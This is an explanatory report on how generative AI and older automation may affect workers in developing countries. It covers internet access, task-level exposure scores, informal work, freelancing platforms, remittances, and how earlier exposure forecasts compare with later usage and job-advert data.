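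The remaining obstacle for software is often the cost of getting online. Suppose a phone and mobile data cost $10 a month. AI would have to save a worker who earns $15 an hour 40 minutes a month to cover that cost, but it would have to save a worker who earns 75 cents an hour more than 13 hours.

Electricity and internet access are also least common where wages are lowest. According to the World Bank, less than half of the population in low-income countries has electricity, and only about a quarter has internet access. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people don't use mobile internet, though about 3.1 billion of them live within reach of a signal. High cost is one reason they remain offline.

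Even a working connection may be too slow. When clinics tried a Google Health tool for detecting an eye disease, uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute. This slowed the queue and limited how many patients nurses could screen.

Some services avoid these obstacles. Ask Viamo Anything lets people dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an AI-generated answer. Other tools run on a phone or laptop without a connection. Both make AI available to more people, although a voice call works poorly for spreadsheets or long documents.

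### Exposed workers without internet access

Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted their exposure estimates to account for internet access. They split each country's exposed jobs into those held by people with access and those held by people without it. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so the share who are both exposed and connected is

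$$0.12 \times 0.10 = 0.012$$

or 1.2% of workers. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online. The adjustment therefore widens the gap between Mali and these countries from roughly three to one to nearly thirty to one.

The analysis covers 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment. Where surveys didn't record internet access, the researchers predicted it from people's age, sex, education and job, together with national figures such as income and electricity access. When they tested these predictions on people whose access they knew, 83% were correct.

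Access differs greatly even between people with the same job.

| Occupation | Online in Poland | Online in Guinea-Bissau |
|---|---|---|
| Shop sales assistants | Nearly all | 4.3% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers | All | 7.8% |

About 442 million jobs across the countries studied are in the categories that lean towards augmentation. People in 67 million of them, or 15%, lack internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is probably larger, because good data are missing for many low-income countries.

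The few people in poor countries whose office jobs AI could automate are much more likely to have internet access. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% have jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those at-risk graduates have internet access. The researchers conclude that developing countries may experience the disruption before the productivity gains. The break-even rule supports their concern, because low pay does little to protect these office workers from cheap software.

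However, the surveys in Mali and the other West African countries studied record whether a household has internet access. For automation, the connection at the office matters more, because an employer with one could replace a clerk who has no internet at home. Household access is also an imperfect measure for augmentation, since someone without it may use the internet at work. The 1.2% is therefore a rough guide to how many Malian workers could use AI, and it leaves out services that work through ordinary phone calls.

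In Mali, the few workers who could use AI in their jobs and have internet access are probably concentrated in the richest households. Gmyrek and colleagues report that AI could augment the jobs of 26% of workers in the richest fifth of households, but that "only 22 percent" have the necessary internet access. The figures are consistent if the 22% refers to those exposed workers. About 6% of workers in the richest fifth could then use AI in their jobs, and they would account for nearly all of the 1.2% reported for the whole country. If the 22% referred to all workers in the richest fifth, they alone would make up about 4% of the national workforce, which is more than the reported total.

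### Scoring each task under local conditions

Internet access is only one of the costs in the break-even rule. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to account for all local conditions at once. They used a language model to judge whether each of 18,797 tasks from the American O*NET database could be automated in each of 124 economies, which together have about 99% of the world's population.

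The researchers reduced each task to a short title. They then gave the title and a country's name to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, and asked about ordinary workplaces there in about 2026. The instructions excluded experimental systems, isolated pilots and the practices of leading firms. The model assigned each task-country pair to one of four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Share of combinations |
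|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation isn't economically credible | 34.5% |
| 1 | Technology may help but doesn't much reduce human work | 24.1% |
| 2 | Technology could take over a meaningful part of the task | 33.8% |
| 3 | Technology could take over a large part of the task | 7.5% |

Levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. They require a technology to be reliable and cheap enough for typical employers to use less human labour. This is the break-even rule in words, but the model received no data on wages, machine prices or electricity costs, so it had to rely on what it had learned about each country in training.

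The exposed share of tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. To measure the effect of local conditions, Garg and colleagues compared each country's labels with those for the same tasks in the United States. In low-income economies, 43.2% of country-task combinations were labelled exposed in the United States but not locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The typical rank correlation with the American order of occupations was 0.76 in low-income countries and 0.95 in high-income ones. Using American scores for low-income countries would therefore misjudge both how much work is exposed and which jobs are most exposed.

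The percentages, including South Sudan's 3.3%, are shares of the tasks in an American database rather than shares of workers. An actuary's task counts as much as a farm labourer's, so if most South Sudanese workers do tasks classified as unexposed, the exposed share of their actual work could be even lower. The 3.3% therefore can't be compared directly with the World Bank's 4.5% of jobs.

Both methods find less exposure in poor countries, but for different reasons. The Bank's results vary with the jobs people hold. The Atlas's headline results use the same list of tasks everywhere and vary only with the model's assessment of local conditions.

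The Atlas also covers older technologies. In low-income countries, more than half of the exposed tasks would be automated mainly by software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, compared with about a quarter in high-income countries. Robots and other machines that do physical work account for roughly 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. An index of generative AI alone would therefore miss much of the automation that is worthwhile in poor countries by the model's estimates.

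In the model, clerical work is exposed to automation even in low-income countries, while factory work becomes more exposed as countries grow richer. This pattern fits the difference between software and machines.

The Atlas and the World Bank differ on the likely effect on workers. In low- and middle-income countries, the Bank found more than three times as many jobs open to augmentation as to automation. In every country in the Atlas, tasks where technology would mainly replace labour outnumber those where it would mainly assist workers. In about half of exposed tasks, technology could do either. Part of the difference comes from definitions. If a tool helps a worker without much reducing the human work in a task, the Atlas puts that task at level 1 and doesn't count it as exposed.

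### Informality before and after controlling for income

Garg and colleagues found that countries with more informal employment have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but that a larger share of those exposed tasks lean towards replacing workers. When they controlled for income per person in 92 countries, the second relationship reversed, with more informal work linked to a smaller share of exposed tasks leaning towards replacement.

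Four invented countries show how this can happen.

| Country | Income | Informal employment | Exposed tasks that lean towards replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 80% | 50% |
| B | Low | 90% | 45% |
| C | High | 10% | 30% |
| D | High | 20% | 25% |

B has more informal work than A but a lower replacement share, and the same is true of D compared with C. Informality and replacement appear to rise together across the four countries because both are higher in the two poor ones.

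Garg and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversed relationship. When firms register their workers, labour costs may rise faster than productivity, which would strengthen the incentive to replace people. Formal firms may also have better records, management and access to finance, which make automation easier. The data can't show which explanation is right, or whether informality has any effect of its own.

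The reversal also depends on the adjustment for income. Informality falls steeply as countries get richer, so few pairs of countries have similar incomes but very different levels of informal work.

Like the occupation-based indices, the Atlas doesn't distinguish between formal and informal workers who do the same task. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that an American task list may describe informal work badly.

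### Is the model repeating what it has read?

A language model given only the name South Sudan may rely on general descriptions of the country as poor, with few machines and little electricity. It could then give almost every task a low score without any information about how people there do it. Such descriptions may be accurate, but they would add little to what national income already shows.

Garg and colleagues tested whether the Atlas's local scores help predict the technology that firms use. One test used a World Bank survey covering 12 countries, including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Korea. The survey records how firms carry out common business functions, from manual methods to advanced equipment. They fitted a statistical model to 11 countries and used it to predict the twelfth, leaving out each country in turn. They did this with scores that were the same everywhere, then with the local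 scores.

| Test | Error before adding local scores | Error with local scores | Countries with lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in business functions | 13.1 | 11.4 | 11 of 12 |
| European firms' use of AI | 11.7 | 10.8 | 19 of 23 |

The first result is encouraging because the survey includes several poor countries, and the researchers predicted each one's results without using its own data. But the comparison model had no information about how countries differ, so a simple measure such as income per person might also have improved its predictions. When the researchers removed the average differences between countries, industries and business functions, the local scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. The scores help distinguish Ethiopia from Korea, but they don't help identify Ethiopian industries that use unusually simple or advanced technology.

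The European test was harder in one respect, because the comparison model already included a measure of each country's readiness for AI. The local scores still reduced the error, but again they captured broad differences and didn't reliably show which industries within a country used more AI. The test covers only Europe, so it provides little evidence about the poorest economies.

Other evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than national income. China ranks above every high-income country in the Atlas, although its income per person is lower. The scores are also related to the share of ChatGPT and Claude use that is for work, after controlling for income, internet use and region. However, the model's training data may have included material about Chinese factories and national patterns of AI use, so these results don't show whether the scores draw on detailed local knowledge or general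 impressions.

In 75.1% of cases, a second language model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave the same label as the original for whether a task was exposed. Garg and colleagues left out country names in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether another model would also put South Sudan at 3.3%. Even if another model did, both could have learned the same generalisations about poor countries. Comparing a sample of the labels with local wages, machine prices and working practices would be a more independent test.

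## How can AI affect workers whose own tasks it cannot do?

Generative AI can't lay bricks, and bricklayers share the lowest score in the ILO–NASK index, 0.09. But AI can still affect their pay by changing how many people compete for building work and how much customers can spend. A bank clerk who loses his job to AI may look for work on building sites, and a family that lives on money from a relative abroad may put off building a house if that relative loses his job. Exposure scores leave out these effects because they measure only what AI could do in a worker's own job.

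### Displaced office workers in informal trades

In a country with little unemployment insurance, an office worker who loses her job often can't afford to stay unemployed. She may start selling food or sewing clothes, and the people already in those trades then have to share their customers with her.

Montes-Rojas and colleagues built a model of this process for a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. Informal businesses in the model use only labour, and each extra hour of work adds less than the one before. An hour of informal work pays

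$$W = p\,\gamma A L^{\gamma - 1}$$

where $p$ is the price of informal goods and services, $A$ is productivity and $L$ is the total hours of informal work. The value of $\gamma$, which the researchers set at 0.65, determines how quickly extra work loses value. If $L$ rises by 10% and nothing else changes, pay falls by about 3.3%, because $1.10^{-0.35}$ is about 0.967.

In the full model, formal firms use machinery, formal workers and imported AI. The effect of cheaper AI depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily firms replace labour with AI. If the price of AI falls by 1% and wages stay the same, firms raise their ratio of AI to labour by about $\sigma$%. AI tends to replace formal workers when $\sigma$ is above 1, but the two complement each other when it is below 1, so cheaper AI then makes firms want more of both.

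The researchers simulated a 1% fall in the price of AI that fades over time. The table gives the changes in thousandths, added up over 20 quarters.

| Outcome | AI replaces formal labour ($\sigma$ = 1.5) | AI complements formal labour ($\sigma$ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

In one model, when AI replaces formal workers, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment rises. Informal employment rises even more when AI complements formal workers, because higher wages draw people into work and higher incomes raise demand for informal services. Since the model starts with equal amounts of formal and informal work, the informal share rises slightly in both cases.

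Pay also rises in both cases. Cheaper AI lets formal firms produce more, which raises incomes, and people spend some of the extra money on informal goods and services. The price $p$ rises enough to outweigh the effect of the additional workers. The model therefore supports the idea that displaced workers move into informal jobs, but not that they drive down earnings there.

The model assumes that people move freely between formal and informal work until both pay the same, so it cannot show a clerk losing pay when she becomes a street seller. It also has a single representative household, so it can't separate winners from losers. In the model, nobody is unemployed or spends time looking for a job, informal businesses never use AI, and firms don't decide whether to register. When AI complements formal labour, the welfare table shows a 0.38% loss from informal labour income, which is hard to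 reconcile with the model's other results, in which informal work and wages both rise.

In the main version of the model, formal employment starts to shrink when $\sigma$ passes about 1.35, not 1, because the gains from higher output outweigh the replacement of workers until then. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if consumers readily switch between formal and informal goods. Nobody has estimated $\sigma$ for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and his co-authors consider values from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible, and formal jobs shrink only in the top third of that range in the main version.

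The simulated effects are tiny because the price of AI falls by only 1%. The model is solved with an approximation that works for small changes, so the results cannot be reliably scaled up to a much larger fall in price. Ranges based on de Souza's estimates for local labour markets in Latin America show formal job losses two to five times as large as those in the model.

### What industrial robots did in Latin America

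Industrial robots have been in use long enough for economists to observe where displaced workers went. Robots replace factory work, so these observations are only indirect evidence about generative AI, which mainly affects office work.

*The impact of robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) covers Argentina, Brazil and Mexico from 2004 to 2016. It measures each district's exposure by combining its initial mix of industries with the number of robots each industry later adopted. For example, a district with many car workers counted as highly exposed if carmakers adopted many robots. Unemployment and informality rose in the more exposed districts relative to the less exposed ones. Robots mainly replaced formal salaried jobs, and some of the people who lost them moved into informal work.

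A higher informality rate would not by itself show that people had moved into informal work. If a district has 50 formal and 50 informal workers, and five of the formal workers lose their jobs and stay unemployed, the informal share of employment rises from 50% to 52.6%, although nobody has taken an informal job. The finding that informal work acted as a buffer is therefore stronger support for the first half of the argument than the informality rate alone.

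The study compares districts, so it can't show whether robots raised informality in a whole country. For instance, if robots made goods cheaper everywhere, every district would benefit and the comparison would miss the gain. This is one reason local losses can coexist with the rising national wages in the model.

Robots in another country can also cost people their jobs. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) combined Colombian social security records from 2011 to 2016 with data on robots in different American industries. It found that American robots reduced employment and earnings in Colombia, as cheaper robot-made American goods replaced Colombian exports. *Robots Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025) reports that people who changed industry or moved elsewhere lost the most. The effects were greater for older and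 high-earning workers and for those in larger firms.

Colombia's social security records cover only formal jobs. A person who disappears from them may be unemployed, retired or working informally. The Colombian research shows that foreign automation can destroy formal jobs, but it can't show how many people moved into informal ones or what they earned there.

*Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) cites Faber's 2020 finding that robots in richer countries eroded the cost advantage of Mexican factory workers. Robots in the United States reduced manufacturing wage employment in Mexican areas where machines could more easily do the existing jobs, but raised it elsewhere. These findings concern trade and wage work, and do not show whether displaced Mexican workers moved into informal jobs.

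### When foreign clients use AI

A business in Australia that once paid a freelancer in Dhaka to write product descriptions can now use a chatbot instead. The freelancer's tasks are exposed to AI. The people who cook her lunch and drive her home do work that is not exposed, but they lose income if she has less to spend.

Betai and Chen studied the loss of foreign work on a large online platform between January 2022 and December 2024. Most clients were in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and most freelancers were in developing countries, especially in South Asia. For each of more than 2,700 skills, they asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the tasks involved. They then compared how outsourcing changed after ChatGPT's launch for skills with higher and lower scores.

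| Outcome for developing countries, at average exposure | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced positions or contracts | −39% | −34% |
| Total contract value | −48% | −43% |
| Active workers | | −35% |

Gmyrek and colleagues cite the 2025 figures. The January 2026 results also include a 53% fall in contract value, but this appears to be a change in log value that the researchers did not convert to a percentage change. Converting it gives $1 - e^{-0.533}$, or about 41%, close to the 43% in their summary.

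The 34% is the estimated loss for a skill with average exposure compared with a skill that AI couldn't do at all. The data included no skill that AI couldn't do at all, since even organising flash mobs scored 1.3 out of 10, so these percentages are not simply the drop in outsourcing that the platform recorded.

The comparison may also overstate the total loss if clients moved their spending to other skills. Suppose clients award 100 contracts for writing and 100 for video editing, then switch ten from writing to video editing. Writing now has 90 contracts, 18% fewer than the 110 for video editing, but the total is still 200. Freelancers in the same country may therefore still receive some of the money that clients no longer spend on writing.

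Freelancers who stayed on the platform had 37% fewer contracts each, but their average contract was worth 41% more, so their earnings showed no statistically significant change. The top 1% increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. People who left may have found other work or lost most of their income, and Betai and Chen list what happened to them as an open question.

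Other research suggests that clients are replacing some freelancers with AI. On one leading platform, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites this result from Demirci and others and notes that many freelancers use the same AI tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. Freelancers in developing countries have often won foreign work by charging less. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which concerns freelancers in Kenya, warns that AI could erode that advantage.

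NUS IREUS's *Levelling the playing field* describes research by Cao and Li on the freelancing platform Upwork, which found that ChatGPT helped non-native English speakers compete with native speakers. This is hard to reconcile with Betai and Chen's finding that losses were concentrated in developing countries and absent in developed ones, but the people who gained may not be the people who lost. Many non-native speakers live in rich countries, and many freelancers in poorer countries already write fluent English.

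Freelancers' losses could spread to the local businesses they buy from. Suppose freelancers in a town earn $100,000 a month from abroad and spend 60% of it at local shops, food stalls and taxis. If their earnings fall by 43% and they cut all their spending in proportion, local businesses lose $25,800 a month in sales. The loss would be smaller if the freelancers drew on savings or found other work. Betai and Chen's data cover the freelancers and their clients, but not the food sellers and drivers.

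Countries with large outsourcing industries have more to lose. Betai and Chen report that business outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines and accounts for 7% to 11% of its GDP. In India, IT and business outsourcing employs more than 4 million. Most of these people work for companies rather than through freelancing platforms, and a company under a long contract may adjust more slowly than a client who hires one person for a week. The platform results therefore suggest that call centres and IT firms could lose work too, but can't be used to estimate how much.

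### Money from relatives abroad

A farmer in Tajikistan may depend more on her son's wages in Moscow than on her own crops. If his pay falls or he loses his job because of AI, she loses income even though AI can't do her farm work.

Murugan and colleagues tried to include this dependence in their national exposure scores, which average the scores of a country's occupations. Tajikistan scores 0.222 on its own jobs, lower than about four-fifths of the countries in their data. In 2024, it received $6.8 billion in remittances, money that migrants send home, equal to 47.9% of GDP. About 79% of its measured remittances came from Russia, which scores 0.298. Accounting for remittances raised Tajikistan's score to 0.300, higher than about three-quarters of countries' scores for their own jobs.

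The new score is slightly higher than Russia's. It therefore can't be an average that gives Tajikistan's domestic income and its Russian remittances weights in proportion to their size. It may reflect only the countries that the remittances come from. A combined measure would be

$$E' = \frac{E_{\text{home}} + r\,E_{\text{abroad}}}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is remittances as a share of GDP. With $r$ = 0.479 and a score of 0.300 for the source countries, Tajikistan's score rises from 0.222 to about 0.247. That is a substantial increase, but still slightly below the middle of the 141 countries. The claim that remittances make Tajikistan more exposed than average therefore depends on how much weight they get.

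Tajikistan's exposure through remittances also depends on what Tajik migrants do in Russia. Murugan and his co-authors used the average score for all Russian jobs, including those of bankers and programmers. If the migrants mostly worked in construction jobs that scored 0.13, the same formula would give Tajikistan a score of about 0.19, lower than its score without remittances. Migrants could still lose building work if AI reduced their Russian customers' incomes, but the Russian average doesn't measure that effect.

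The remittance data also have weaknesses. The totals are mostly from 2024, but the shares from each sending country are from 2021, and the World Bank estimated those shares largely from where migrants live. For Tajikistan, the 2021 estimates cover only $2.92 billion, less than half of what the country received in 2024.

As in Tajikistan, the exposure score rises in 18 of the 19 countries with remittances above 10% of GDP when Murugan and colleagues include the money from abroad. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances equal about a quarter of GDP, and more than 80% of them come from the United States. American jobs have an average score of 0.323, while the averages in the three countries range from 0.231 to 0.251.

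Families with greater exposure through remittances could receive more money or less. A Honduran nurse in Texas whose pay rises because AI makes her more productive, for example, could send more home. The calculation identifies countries that depend on labour markets more exposed than their own, but it does not measure any change in remittances caused by AI.

### Office jobs that never appear

AI could leave some people worse off by preventing jobs from being created. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that it could close off office work as a route to secure jobs for women and young people, a possibility they call a "white-collar bypass".

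Suppose a country has three clerks per 100 workers. Without AI, economic growth would have raised the number to 12 over 20 years, but with AI it rises only to six. Nobody has lost a job, and labour surveys show that the clerical share of employment has doubled. But six workers in every 100 now do other work when they would have been clerks without AI. Some may sell from market stalls and compete with existing stallholders for customers.

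Exposure estimates weight each occupation by the number of people who do it now, so they can't capture the loss of office jobs that a country would otherwise have gained as it grew richer. Mozambique's exposure score is low because it has few office jobs. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up only 5% of its employment, according to Murugan and colleagues.

Three observations support the case for a bypass: clerical jobs have the highest exposure to automation, employers in poor countries can already reach the software, and new office jobs usually go to people starting their careers. Gmyrek et al. cite American research by Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. If employers in Maputo also respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners,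 office employment could grow more slowly without any layoffs.

Gmyrek and colleagues compare the bypass to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment starts to fall at a lower level of national income than it did in countries that industrialised earlier. If AI is closing off office work in a similar way, countries that reach a given income after ChatGPT's release in 2022 should have fewer clerical workers than earlier countries had at the same income. They don't test this, and only a few years have passed since the release. The ILO presents the loss of this route to better jobs as a concern, not as something that has already happened.

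Before blaming a shortfall in clerical jobs on generative AI, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of older technology. Spreadsheets, payroll programs and online banking had already reduced the need for clerks, so countries that grew richer after 2000 might have fewer of them even without AI.

AI could also create office jobs. A small wholesaler that can't afford a bookkeeper, a translator and a sales assistant might hire one clerk who uses AI to do parts of all three jobs. In the model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues, formal employment grows when AI complements formal workers. Whether office employment grows depends on how many businesses hire their first clerk and how many others manage with fewer clerks.

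The harm to women who could not find clerical jobs would depend on what they did instead. A school leaver who trained as a nurse might earn as much as she would have in an office. Another might work unpaid on her family's farm, which would lower the country's measured exposure to AI.

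## Have exposure estimates predicted what happened?

People use chatbots most for the kinds of work that the newer indices score highest, and most in the countries with the highest national scores. This supports the indices, although national income predicts use of the chatbot Claude slightly better than exposure does. Evidence on jobs is scarcer and comes almost entirely from formal employers. The 2016 figures are harder to test because the World Bank never said when the exposed jobs would disappear.

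### Employment in Ethiopia and India since 2016

Jim Yong Kim claimed in his prepared text, *Opening Remarks by World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim* (2017), that automation would wipe out two-thirds of jobs in developing countries. VOA Zimbabwe reported that he also said it was not clear how fast this would happen.

Neither Ethiopia nor India has seen employment fall by anything close to its exposure estimate. If 85% of Ethiopia's jobs had disappeared after 2016 without being replaced, the share of people aged 15 and over in work would have fallen from about 74% to 11%. In India, losing 69% of jobs would have cut that share from 53% to about 16%.

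The ILO estimates this share, the employment-to-population ratio, for every year. FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes the series. In FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for Ethiopia* (2025), the ratio falls from 74.4% in 2016 to 65.4% in 2024. The 2026 edition gives 66.2% for 2024.

The fall of eight or nine points may not reflect what happened in Ethiopia, so it may not be the start of the predicted losses. The ratio drops by 1.6 or 1.7 points every year from 2014 to 2019, which suggests that the ILO's model filled in the years between two surveys with a nearly straight line. The World Bank's *Employment in Urban and Rural Ethiopia* reports that standard labour market indicators improved overall between 2014 and 2019, while the modelled ratio fell by eight points. Our World in Data's *Employment-to-population ratio* (2026), which uses the same ILO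 series, warns that the values for years without data are highly uncertain and advises against using them to compare countries.

Even if the fall is real, automation may not have caused it. The ratio also falls when more young people stay in school, or when a new survey stops counting some household farmers as employed. And the number of Ethiopians in work probably still grew. Given the fall in the ratio, the adult population had to grow by about 1.6% a year to keep that number steady, and Ethiopia's population has grown faster than that.

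India's employment-to-population ratio rose from 49.2% in 2021 to 53.3% in 2025, partly because of recovery from the pandemic (FRED, *Employment to Population Ratio for India*, 2026). The 2025 figure is almost the same as the 1991 figure of 53.5% (FRED, *Employment to Population Ratio for India*, 2025). Farming, which the Bank probably scored as highly automatable, kept a steady share of Indian employment from 2014 to 2023.

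These ratios would show a collapse in employment, but they would miss people who moved into informal work or lost income without losing their jobs.

### Why an estimate without a date is hard to refute

The share of jobs that a technology has displaced by year $T$ depends on three things:

$$D(T) = E \times a(T) \times d(T)$$

$E$ is the share of jobs exposed to the technology. $a(T)$ is the share of those jobs in which somebody has adopted it by year $T$, and $d(T)$ is the share of adoptions that cause a worker to lose her job or earnings. The two-thirds figure from 2016 estimates only $E$.

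Suppose that automation has displaced 1% of the jobs in a developing country. That would be 1.5% of exposed jobs if two-thirds of all jobs were exposed, or 22% if only 4.5% were. Either rate could be true, so this observation fits two exposure estimates that differ fifteenfold. Finding no displacement would also fit both, since adoption might not have begun.

The World Bank wrote in 2016 that low- and middle-income countries could expect "substantial disruptions, albeit with a time lag", but it didn't say how long the lag would be. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had suggested a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two", which could run until 2033.

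A ranking of occupations is easier to prove wrong. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 0.038 probability of computerisation, far below the 0.69 for cleaners. Within ten years, language models could draft articles and advertisements, and clients were posting fewer writing jobs on freelancing platforms. This counts against Frey and Osborne's view of which work was hardest for machines, though one occupation can't refute a set of probabilities. Slow adoption can't explain the error, because they were estimating what technology could do.

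The 2016 report's forecast that disruption would come first to advanced economies can also be tested. Later evidence hasn't contradicted it so far, as the studies of job adverts below show.

### Do people use AI for the work that the indices score highest?

In the World Bank paper *From predictions to practice*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber compared exposure scores with a sample of conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Anthropic had matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, which the researchers used to work out how much Claude use belonged to each occupation.

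AI use was generally higher in occupations with higher exposure. Information technology professionals ranked highest on both measures. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but relatively little use. The researchers suggest that managers may worry about the privacy of business decisions, lack time to experiment, or work in organisations that aren't yet used to delegating to AI.

The indices have been called "remarkably accurate predictors" of adoption, but part of this success was almost guaranteed, since any index that gives physical work a low score will match the usage data. It is harder to predict which office workers will use AI most, and getting managers wrong matters there because they are a large group.

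The data also show which occupation a task belongs to, which may not be the user's. A market trader's request for an advertisement may count as marketing work, and a student's request for help with a program may count as software development. A match between exposure and use therefore shows that people bring the expected tasks to Claude, but not that those people work in the exposed occupations.

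In middle-income countries, information technology workers' tasks made up 48% of use and teachers' tasks 24%. The remaining 28% covered all other occupations, including clerks, who have the highest exposure to automation in the ILO–NASK index. The researchers left out low-income countries because there were too few conversations to analyse.

### Do the national scores predict more than income does?

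Murugan and colleagues compared their national exposure scores with Claude use in 114 countries during a week in February 2026. A score 0.10 higher was associated with about 12 times as much use per working-age person. By that relationship, India (score 0.217) would have about 2.7 times as much use per working-age person as Ethiopia (0.177).

The same relationship implies that people in Niger, which scores 0.241, use Claude about 1.8 times as much as people in India. This is hard to believe because Niger is much poorer, and it suggests that usage depends on income as well as on the recorded mix of jobs.

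Murugan and his co-authors checked this by adding national income and the share of white-collar jobs to their model. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of Claude use, so an exposure score 0.10 higher multiplies predicted use by $10^{0.1b}$, where $b$ is the coefficient on exposure.

| Held constant | Coefficient $b$ | Use when exposure is 0.10 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.643 | 12 times |
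| National income | 3.561 | 2.3 times |
| National income and white-collar share | 0.056 | 1.01 times |

Among countries with similar incomes, the more exposed ones still use Claude more. But once the model also includes the share of white-collar jobs, exposure adds almost nothing. That last estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.5 times, because national exposure follows the white-collar share so closely that the two are hard to separate.

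National income alone explains 84% of the variation in Claude use between countries, and exposure alone explains 77%. Murugan and his co-authors also tested their scores against a Microsoft measure of AI adoption and OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use. Exposure alone predicted both, but it again added almost no predictive power once they included income and white-collar jobs. The Global Automation Atlas has a similar weakness, because its local scores captured broad differences between countries but hardly any within them.

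Rich and poor countries also differ far more in use than in exposure. The World Bank reports the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025.

| Countries | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but jobs in high-income countries were only about three times as exposed. If use rose in proportion to exposure, that would leave a twelvefold gap unexplained, which the Bank attributes to people and firms in poorer countries being less ready to use AI productively. The gap across whole populations is wider, because only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online. Fewer than two in every thousand people there would have been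 using ChatGPT.

These figures come from website traffic, and the Bank counted internet addresses as users. Someone with a laptop and a phone may count twice, which probably inflates the figure for rich countries most. The traffic data also omit much of the use in China, so the upper-middle-income figure is too low.

### Job adverts after ChatGPT

The broadest evidence on displacement comes from a study of 555 million online job adverts in 84 countries, half of them high-income. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a seminar notice from AMRO, an economic research office for East and Southeast Asia, summarises the study. The researchers compared occupations that AI could more easily replace with less replaceable ones, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

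This design is called difference-in-differences. If adverts for bookkeepers fell by 10% and adverts for teachers fell by 4%, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 6%. Comparing the two occupations removes the effect of a recession that hits both equally. The researchers also adjusted for each occupation's overall exposure to generative AI and sensitivity to interest rates. Liu, Wang and Yu used the same approach for the United States in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, and explain that comparing occupations with similar exposure helps separate replacement from assistance. The study is therefore closer to a test of the distinction between automation and augmentation than of exposure itself.

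In high-income countries, job adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. In low- and middle-income countries, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The Bank forecast this pattern in 2016, although for a wider range of technologies. Displacement was also larger in countries with more AI use, longer schooling, better English and more trade in digital services, even after the researchers allowed for income.

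A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing happened. The World Bank points out that the adverts aren't fully representative of poorer countries, and that an overall average could hide losses in particular industries.

Using South Asian job adverts from 196,202 firms, the Bank estimated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure reduced job postings by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release. The effect was larger for foreign multinationals' local operations, which can move work between countries more easily, and smaller for local firms without foreign customers. Monthly adverts fell by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations that AI could readily replace. In China, a study of adverts from 2018 to 2024 also found losses, mainly in entry-level and high-wage jobs in larger, richer cities.

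| Place | Occupations or firms | Estimated change in job adverts |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | More replaceable occupations | −5.8% |
| Low- and middle-income countries | More replaceable occupations | Small, not significant |
| South Asia | Firms with higher exposure | −1.6% |
| South Asia | Most exposed, replaceable white-collar occupations | −20% |

A 20% fall in job adverts reduces the number of jobs by much less than 20%. Suppose that clerks make up 3% of a country's workforce and employers normally replace 10% of them each year. If employers hire 20% fewer replacements, the number of clerks falls by 2% in a year. That is 0.06% of all jobs, which is too small a change for a national labour survey to detect. But a school leaver looking for her first clerical job would find 20% fewer openings.

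*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) analysed 368 million American job adverts and found that adverts for the most exposed occupations fell by about 8.6% after ChatGPT's release. It found no effect on the balance between junior and senior jobs after the release, so evidence from China that beginners lost most may not apply everywhere.

Employers may also change the kind of people they hire more than the number they hire. Khosravi and Liu reached this conclusion in a working paper based on 77.8 million adverts in 186 countries, according to *Inside the AI Revolution* by LinkUp, a company that sells job advert data. Counting adverts alone would not show such a change.

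### Exposed sectors were growing

The World Bank also divided industries into four groups by their exposure to AI and measured how employment had shifted between them over roughly a decade. In low- and middle-income countries, the most exposed group's share of employment rose, while the least exposed group's share fell by about four percentage points.

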